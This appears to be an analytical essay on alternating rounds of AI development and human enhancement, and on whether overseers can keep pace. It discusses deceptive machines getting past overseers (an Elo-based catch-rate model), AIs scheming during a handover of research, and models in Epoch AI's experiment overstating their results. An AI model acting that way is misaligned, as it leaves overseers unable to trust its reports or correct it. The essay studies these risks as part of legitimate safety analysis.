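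A commenter replied that the same argument would rule out moral education. If people usually judge well but occasionally fail catastrophically, they can use their good judgment to design a remedy. Persson and Savulescu likewise expect the treatment to be risky at first and to become safer as people improve.

That is a fair answer for ordinary human failings, which people have long experience guarding against. It is weaker for a new machine, because its faults may be unknown and may skew every treatment it designs in the same direction.

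### Breaking the circle

Computer security has a close parallel. A compiler turns programmers' code into a working program, and programmers use existing compilers to build new ones. Ken Thompson showed in a lecture that a compiler could secretly insert a fault into every new version of itself. Reading the new version's code would not reveal the fault, which exists only in the working program.

Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* proposes checking a suspect compiler with a second, trusted one. Programmers use the trusted compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the final program is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler has added nothing that is not in the source code.

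People could check an enhancement designed by one machine by having a second machine, which had no part in building the first, design a treatment from the same data. Two sound designs might differ, so people would have to investigate every difference instead of looking for an exact match. The second machine would have to be about as capable as the first, which means paying for two research programmes. Even models from different companies may share faults because they learn from much the same text.

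An easier safeguard is to require approval from the previous level of overseers, whom the machine has not helped to change, but they understand less of its work than the enhanced people do.

The overseers could also write tests of fault-finding, keep them secret from the machine, and give them to people before and after the enhancement. A drop in scores would be a clear warning. The tests would go out of date, though, because nobody could write questions about discoveries the machine has yet to make.

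Another option is to give different groups different enhancements, so that one group might notice what another has stopped seeing. This makes each treatment harder to test, because fewer people receive it. If a side effect harms one person in a hundred, a trial of 300 people has a 95% chance of including at least one person it harms. Splitting those people into three groups of 100, each given a different treatment, lowers that chance to 63% for each treatment.

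Finally, the overseers could allow only enhancements that people fully understand, such as a course in which specialists can check every lesson. That would keep the machine's influence visible but give up the largest gains. It seems reasonable to use secret tests and outside approval in every round, and to pay for a second machine when the treatment is hard to reverse.

### Why people might be safer to improve

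Yudkowsky has long favoured making people smarter over building smarter machines. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, appears to be the fullest statement of the case. It describes humans as "pre-aligned" because even the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Modestly enhanced people would keep the same kind of brain and emotions, whereas an AI trained to sound human may have very different motives.

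The enhanced people would need to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, but they would not have to be superintelligent themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting ideas to work that don't. They compare researchers who now think they have solved alignment to alchemists who thought they could make gold. In a post quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, Yudkowsky said that today's civilisation would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it cannot tell real progress from bogus.

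tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, adds a simpler argument. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. Good outcomes also seem to need more understanding than bad ones, especially when people get only one attempt.

These arguments support only part of the alternating procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI companies to shut down first, and a large number of enhanced researchers to then have years or decades to work. They would accept carefully targeted AI for biology but say their plan cannot run alongside general AI development. They also say the enhanced people should be visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. Even then, they think it is reasonable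 to worry about a power grab.

tsvibt argues that if everybody can get an enhancement, the majority also becomes better at restraining people who misuse it. If only a few can get it, they may escape that restraint. The alternating procedure deliberately enhances a few people first, so it creates this danger in every round, at least until others catch up.

### What nobody can see in a changed brain

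An obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that the case against trusting a machine also applies to an altered brain. Both are complex systems that nobody can fully understand. Someone who fears very intelligent machines should also fear a person with an IQ of 300 and an ordinary desire for status.

Defenders answer that people's concern for others already helps to drive what they do, while a language model might produce kind words for reasons unrelated to kindness. Small changes to a brain would probably leave that concern in place. This argument seems right for a better education or a mild drug, but it is less reassuring for large changes to the brain, which many rounds of enhancement would presumably require eventually.

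The best evidence on changed brains comes from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) reports that some patients have developed an excessive sex drive and others have become apathetic. *Losing Meaning* reports that some patients whose personality changed insist that they are the same as before, or feel that they have got their old selves back, while their families disagree. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about personality and identity. Cases may be especially hard to handle when patients do not recognise that their mental state is causing problems.

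A critical review cited in *Deep Brain Stimulation for Consciousness Disorders; Technical and Ethical Considerations* found that discussions of the treatment give such changes more attention than their frequency justifies. The patients were also seriously ill, so their experience may not predict what would happen to healthy people. But the cases do show that overseers should not rely only on enhanced people's own accounts of whether they have changed, and should also ask those who knew them well.

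Richter (2026) points out in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that doctors may be able to switch an implant off but cannot easily reverse the surgery. Stimulation might also leave permanent changes in the brain. In one much-discussed case, stimulation relieved a man's Parkinson's disease but made him manic. His doctors switched the device off before asking what he wanted, and he chose to have it back on. If an enhancement can be paused, overseers could similarly ask people for their views with it on and with it off, but they would still have to decide which answer counts.

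Enhanced people could also become untrustworthy without any damage to their brains. The sequel to tsvibt's essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists ways in which greater intelligence could make matters worse, though its author doubts many of them:

- Ordinary people may find it harder to tell when a much more intelligent person is mistaken, lying or overconfident.
- People who are used to being the smartest in the room may stop taking advice.
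- Those who volunteer early may be unusually reckless or ambitious.
- A close group of enhanced people may make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another.

The essay also compares raising intelligence without wisdom to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the self-control. In response to the argument that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest, it says that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change could weaken them even if the new level would be safer in the long run. These points suggest that developers should select volunteers for judgment and restraint as well as ability, and test those qualities again after the enhancement.

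### When an enhanced person disagrees

*Moral learning* is a change in a person's values that follows from better facts or arguments, as when someone realises that a group they had ignored can suffer. Value drift may have no such basis, but the two can look the same to an outside observer.

*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes two imaginary people who start out quick-tempered and dishonest. Alison becomes a better person through years of reflection and practice, while Beth takes a pill that gives her the same outlook. No one could tell from their final views which of them took the pill. Getting her new values from a pill doesn't make them wrong, but Beth may be unable to say why she came to hold them.

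Suppose a machine has designed a drug that prevents a common dementia and improves memory in healthy people. One year into a five-year trial, twelve people the machine helped enhance want to release the drug to everyone. They argue that it would prevent 100,000 cases a year, so waiting four more years would mean 400,000 avoidable cases. The overseers from the previous level reply that giving people a drug that might damage their judgment is worse than withholding one that might help. The twelve used to agree but now think that letting harm happen is as bad as causing it.

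The new principle is no proof of corruption, since Persson and Savulescu also reject the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. But it is convenient for the twelve, because releasing the drug would bring the next round forward. The overseers could look for evidence such as this:

| What to examine | Suggests learning | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Independent researchers confirm the number of cases and the risks | The estimate leaves out the harm that a slow side effect could do |
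| When the view changed | After the twelve studied the argument | Soon after their treatment, before they had seen the figures |
| Other people | Unenhanced people, and people enhanced in other ways, often reach the same view when they have enough time | Almost nobody reaches it except people who had this treatment |
| Other cases | The twelve accept the principle when it costs them money or delays the next round | They use it only when it supports what they already want |
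| Pausing the enhancement | They still accept the argument when they reread it | They find their earlier reasoning strange or callous |

The fourth test is probably the most useful. Persson and Savulescu stress that abandoning the distinction makes morality far more demanding for well-off people, who could do much more to help the poor. If the twelve believed this, their spending should change.

The last test is less reliable, because people may lose the ability to follow a sound but difficult argument when the enhancement stops. Persuading the overseers would not prove much either, since more capable people can often make a bad argument convincing. A clever group that expected these tests could prepare for them, so the overseers should watch what its members do when they have no reason to expect a test.

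The overseers may be able to act before they know who is right. They could offer the drug to consenting people who are likely to develop dementia soon and have the most to gain. Healthy people, and anyone who oversees the machine, would wait for the trial to finish. The twelve should welcome this if they care mainly about preventing dementia. If they still insist that healthy people get the drug at once, they should explain to the overseers what other reason they have.

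### When repetition repairs errors

One view is that small errors accumulate over repeated rounds until somebody loses control. The more hopeful view is that people or machines that are good enough will correct their own faults and build better successors.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* develops the hopeful view for machines. It considers handing over almost all the work of building and aligning new AI, along with decisions about strategy and dangers from other sources. The first AIs could be imperfect and still be in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they were aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The term compares this to a bowl, where a ball released anywhere inside the rim rolls towards the bottom.

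A reasonable standard for the first AIs, in this account, is to match the best human safety researchers in judgment and ability. The AIs would also have to keep their values through the equivalent of years or decades of work and watch one another for drift. They would need to keep checking whether the handover was going well, and bring people back into the work if that was better than the alternatives.

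Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. Given a good start, it tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%, even with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month, over outside dangers. But it mostly assumes that developers have already made sure the first AIs are not scheming against them, which is a large part of the difficulty. It also calls a rushed handover hugely risky and would much prefer more time.

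Critics of this kind of bootstrapping object to relying on an untried method when nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is and a failure could be final. One critic compares this to planning a moon landing before anyone has discovered metalworking, and taking comfort in having moved from maple rockets to oak ones. This is a strong objection to going ahead on hope alone, but it does not rule out the basin. People who expect a rival to go ahead with a worse plan may still think bootstrapping is the best choice available.

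Companies also might not do the repairs. They already employ people who could work on alignment, yet most of their researchers work on making AI more capable, and they may use AI researchers in the same way. Devoting even a fixed share of effort to safety could produce more safety work as AI speeds up research, but that helps only if the share is large enough. Redwood Research calls the extra effort safety requires a tax and thinks it could be anywhere from negligible to ten times the effort that goes into capability.

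A simple model shows what repair has to achieve. Let F be the seriousness of the faults at one level, on any convenient scale. Then

faults at the next level = k × F + c

where k is the share of existing faults that survives repair, allowing for any that grow more serious as ability rises, and c is the new faults that the round adds. If k is 0.5 and c is 2, faults settle at 4 wherever they start. If k is 1 or more, they keep growing.

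But people or machines with serious faults are probably worse at repair, so k should rise with F. Suppose k = 0.5 + F/40 and c = 1.6. If a level starts with F at 12, F falls to about 8 after five rounds and eventually approaches 4. If it starts at 20, F rises to about 51 after five rounds. The threshold between improving and getting worse is 16, and a level just above it would look only slightly worse than one just below. Real overseers would not know where the threshold is and could not measure F directly.

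For repair to outrun error, then, four things have to be true:

1. Each level can find most of the serious faults it has inherited.
2. It wants to correct them, including faults that benefit it.
3. Its corrections remove more than the new round adds.
4. It has time to finish before it builds the next level or a rival forces its hand.

The first two fail when a fault also prevents its own detection, unless people at earlier levels can still follow enough of the work to find the fault themselves.

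### Whether to begin the next round

No published version of the procedure appears to include a full set of conditions for continuing. The arguments above suggest at least these:

| Condition | Evidence required | Sign of failure | Can people undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine gave honest advice about the enhancement | A separate team, using another machine, can explain every important part of the design | The machine left out a known risk or an unexplained part of the design | Yes, before anyone receives the enhancement. Developers can restore an earlier model but not recover copies that have escaped |
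| Enhanced people are better at finding the machine's faults | They find more planted errors than before, without the machine's help, and still do so six months later | They do better on most subjects but worse on this machine's work | Often for an assistant or a drug, though side effects may last. Perhaps not for an implant |
| They still want to report faults | They report the faults they find as often as before, including ones that would delay the next round | They notice problems but excuse them | Developers can remove people from their posts, but may not be able to restore their earlier motives |
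| Any change in their values has good reasons behind it | The change passes tests like those in the dementia case | They apply a new principle only when it benefits them or the machine | People can reverse many decisions, but not always the change in a brain |
| People at the previous level can still stop the work | In a full rehearsal, they halt it and keep essential services running without the new machine | The rehearsal fails, or those in charge keep postponing it | Usually in early rounds. Much less so once enhanced people control what everyone else needs |
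| Repair is outrunning error | Independent reviewers find fewer serious faults than in the last round, using methods at least as good | Serious faults are still open when the round is due to end | Yes, if developers stop before the next level inherits them |
| There is time to finish the checks | Every test ends on its original schedule | People shorten a trial to meet a deadline or beat a rival | They can repeat a test, but not recover a lead they have lost |

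The next round should begin only if every condition holds, and missing evidence should count as a reason to wait. If a condition fails, the overseers could pause new enhancements while they investigate, and restrict the machine to work that people can check. They may not need to reverse everything. They should withdraw the machine if it gave dishonest advice, and suspend enhanced people from decisions about the next round if they have become less willing to report faults.

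Pausing may be harder in a race. Redwood Research argues that if people can't slow down and have too little time to do better themselves, letting the AIs try to repair a troubled handover could be better than halting it. Developers who want to be able to choose whether to continue after a round therefore have to secure time for a pause before the round begins.

The steps that are easiest to undo should come first. An AI assistant can come before a drug, and a drug before an implant, with each going to a few people before many. Enhanced people should be given authority just as cautiously. They could begin by giving advice, then make decisions that others can overturn, and gain final control over the next round last, if at all. It may be impossible to take power back from people who have become better at keeping it, even if an old version of a program can be restored in minutes.

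## Keeping humans and machines in step when machines improve faster

A round cannot end until both the human and the machine improvements are complete. Developers can build a new machine in months, but it may take years to find out whether a new drug meant to raise intelligence has damaged people's judgment.

The table shows how many machines developers could build while people completed one enhancement, if each machine took four months to build and test. The last column shows how many they could build if AI research became twice as fast.

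| Human enhancement | Time it takes | New machines at four months each | New machines at two months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course with an AI tutor | 3 months | Less than 1 | 1 |
| Drug with a long safety trial | 5 years | 15 | 30 |
| Brain implant, on an optimistic estimate | 15 years | 45 | 90 |
| Embryo selection | About 23 years | 69 | 138 |

If developers built fifteen more machines during the drug trial, each 100 points better than the last at getting past its overseers, the total gain would be 1,500 points. On the Elo scale used by Engels and colleagues, overseers who began with a 600-point advantage would catch the first machine, if it were deceptive, 95% of the time and the fifteenth less than 1% of the time. A drug that added 100 points to the overseers' skill would raise their chance of catching the fifteenth to only 1%.

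If the developers waited instead, they would work for four months in each round and then pause for five years. Machine development would be paused about 94% of the time, and ten rounds would take 53 years.

A better machine could speed up the drug's design but not the trial. If the design took a year before the trial began, a machine that did it ten times faster would cut the total from 6 years to 5.1. Researchers could also start a new trial every four months, so that after five years a newly enhanced group would be ready for each new machine. But the machine that designed each group's drug would by then be fifteen generations behind the newest one. The gap would stop growing once it reached about 1,500 points.

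AI assistants and short courses are the only human enhancements fast enough to keep up with machines at this pace. Slower ones can keep up only if developers hold the machines back from the start.

### How fast the machine half is moving

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

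The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

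METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. AI still could not by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers can't check much of this.

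Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration, which it meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said in a public document that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and the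 models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the laboratory's AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. However, in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

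These statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing much of the work needed just to maintain the old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to more recent progress.

Two studies of narrower tasks also seem to conflict. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them. Across eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert in reaching the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

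Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one designed by humans, which they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

Choosing the next experiment on a given problem is easier than inventing a new method, which probably explains most of the difference. The models also differed, since Opus 5.5 was not one of the two that Epoch AI tested this way. Even the TasteVal results look less dramatic when measured by the models' final scores, which double about every 14.6 months and show no recent change in trend. If extra computing power adds little to an expert's score near the end of a task, a model that scores slightly higher will appear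 far more efficient.

Uneven help of this kind can still speed up a whole laboratory. If AI makes half the work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 55% as long, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast, so further acceleration depends on the work that people still have to do.

### Whether each round makes the next one easier

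According to an old argument, machines' improvement will slow down by itself. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recounts half a century of attempts to build programs that could keep improving themselves, all of which eventually stopped improving. Two programs by Douglas Lenat came closest. AM searched for interesting mathematical ideas, and Eurisko could also revise the rules that guided its search. Both began well and then stalled. Many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the *bootstrap fallacy*.

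Hall adds two reasons to think the failures were not accidental. First, no known animal improves its own intelligence without limit, and chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI however long they try. Second, a system that learns quickly must make strong assumptions about what it will find, and these limit what it can learn.

Hall was most convinced by the reply that science has no obvious ceiling, even though every scientist does. Scientists die and forget things, but the community keeps their results and replaces its basic ideas when those ideas stop working. A machine as capable as a person could in principle imitate that community. The alternating procedure resembles science more than it resembles Eurisko, because it keeps many people involved and gives them better tools. But science has taken centuries, so we can't infer much from its success about how fast the procedure could run.

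Whether improvement speeds up depends on how much each new machine accelerates research and how much harder the next step is. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months. If each machine makes research 1.5 times as fast and each new step needs 1.2 times as much work, the second generation takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third 7.7. If each machine instead makes research 1.2 times as fast and each step needs 1.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19.

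Taken literally, the first case implies infinitely many generations within five years. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that practical limits will flatten such a curve long before that, but treats the point where they take effect as unknown.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is strong evidence against the idea that systems of this kind always stall at a low level. It doesn't settle whether a machine could keep improving without people, because people still do important parts of the research.

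Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects the acceleration was a one-off jump. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance were compounding, the leading models might by now be improving at four times the original rate, but each company has sped up only once. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later.

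METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, which leaves some room for nostalgebraist's explanation. A steady pace through 2027 would support that explanation, while a second doubling at Anthropic would support compounding.

Faster research also can't speed up everything that progress depends on. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year better hardware multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a total of about 11. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress alone, algorithms would multiply it by 9 each year, and the total would be about 34. The yearly total would triple, but the exponential growth rate would rise by only about 45%, because 34 is roughly 11 to the power of 1.45.

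Nobody has yet shown that gains in human intelligence compound. Northcutt and colleagues did not test whether people taught by AI become better at using AI to learn more. Even if they do, the next drug trial would still take five years.

### Holding the machines back

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

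This rule suits the alternating procedure in one respect, because it restricts only work on better AI. During the wait, developers could still use the new model to teach people or search for safer drugs while the overseers tested it.

Other proposals would let governments decide the length of the delay. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asks the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, enough time to build four more machines at four months each.

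| Proposal | Delay or limit | Human enhancement it leaves time for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | Learning to use a new assistant |
| Amodei's legal wait | 60 to 90 days at first | A course of about three months |
| SAFE AI Act | Whatever limit the government sets | Possibly a drug trial, if the limit stayed in force for years |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Whatever pace governments agree on | Possibly a drug trial, if they agreed to wait that long |

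An agency would have to make Amodei's 90-day wait about twenty times longer to cover a five-year trial. A fixed wait also ends on schedule even if the enhancement has failed. The alternating procedure needs a wait that ends only when the overseers have shown they can find the new machine's faults.

The proposed wait would also slow AI less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait for the new one. If a developer finished a model every two months and waited two months to use each, its researchers would always be one model behind but would never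 have to stop.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports similar results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, but stresses that the uncertainty is high. The two estimates are not independent evidence, because both come from the same group's modelling.

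Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed a training run. Lifland's modelling suggests that this six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Some critics think the approach is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be suggesting 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85 km/h and repeated that the driver needs to stop. Even if Claude is six generations away from a critical level, as Häggström optimistically assumes, the waits would add up to only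 twelve weeks.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very low would take many years. He also favours capping the computing power that developers may use for AI research. This would cover work with old models as well as new ones, so it would close the gap left by the waiting period.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Even the extra year or two he hoped pacing might bring would be too short for a five-year trial. On timing alone, the critics are right that the alternating procedure needs much more than his present proposal if it includes slow enhancements. If the only enhancements are assistants and courses, a 90-day wait could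 be about right.

### The advantage of skipping the human half

Suppose two developers each need four months to build a machine. One then spends three months teaching its overseers, so its rounds take seven months. The other starts on the next machine immediately. After 28 months, the careful developer has built four machines and its rival has built seven. If each machine adds 100 points, the rival is 300 points ahead.

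The careful developer can keep up only if teaching people makes each of its steps 75% larger. If each round included a five-year drug trial, it would take 64 months, and each step would have to be sixteen times as large, far more than any known enhancement achieves.

The rival may also attract more customers and investment, which would help it build even faster. The careful developer could respond by shortening the course, then making it optional, and finally relying on an assistant that people can use from the first day. It might still call this human enhancement, even though its overseers would no longer have time to learn anything lasting.

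A lead would give some extra time, but current leads are short. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best model with downloadable weights scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. A three-month course would use up about half of a lead that long.

Amodei hopes that competition can also favour safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Companies might adopt overseer training this way if it helped them recruit, but they seem less likely to copy a five-year wait, which would be a much greater sacrifice.

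Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over others but accelerates the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's staying ahead encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers this a bad trade-off if even the best practices are inadequate.

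A law that applied to every developer in a country would remove the domestic advantage of skipping the human rounds. Lifland argues that such a law would not be enough for a slowdown of many years, because the American lead over China is far shorter than that. Human enhancements that take many years would therefore need an international agreement, and inspectors would have to be able to tell whether a laboratory was secretly using its newest model for research.

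### Whether keeping people involved is faster

If Weston and Foerster are right that humans and AI make faster progress together than AI does alone, much of this competitive problem disappears, because a developer that cut people out of the work would fall behind.

Some evidence suggests that, for now, AI still benefits from human help. METR found that AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training by itself, and people still contribute to most of Google's code changes. In Epoch AI's experiment, two models working alone recovered only a small part of what human researchers had achieved. Both models overstated their results, so a person checking the work might also have kept them from pursuing false leads.

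Other evidence on the productivity of people who use AI concerns a different question. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) reported that AI tools made them about three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Software developers in METR's first trial overestimated such gains.

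These results suggest that AI makes people more productive. Weston and Foerster's proposal also requires people to make AI more productive, and the TasteVal results suggest that people may already not do so on some tasks. If Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than the best expert, a person who insists on choosing them could slow the work down. But TasteVal did not include teams of people and models, so it can't show whether an expert could have improved on the model's choices.

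A direct test would compare AI alone, people alone and the two together on the same unpublished research problems. Each group would get the same computing power and the same number of weeks, and independent judges would score the results without knowing who produced them. If the problems were published, models might already know the answers, as two newer models did when Epoch AI tested them on its problem. The claim would hold only if the mixed teams beat both other groups.

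Recruitment would matter too. In METR's second trial, pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, and many developers avoided working without AI. Researchers could reduce that problem by paying more and assigning whole projects at random, so that developers couldn't hold back the tasks where AI helps most.

To test the human half of a round, the experiment should include another group of mixed teams whose members first take a three-month course. The three months would have to count towards their time. If these teams still finished first, a developer would have a commercial reason to keep training its people. The researchers would need to repeat the test with every new generation of models, because people could speed up the work in one round but delay it in the next.
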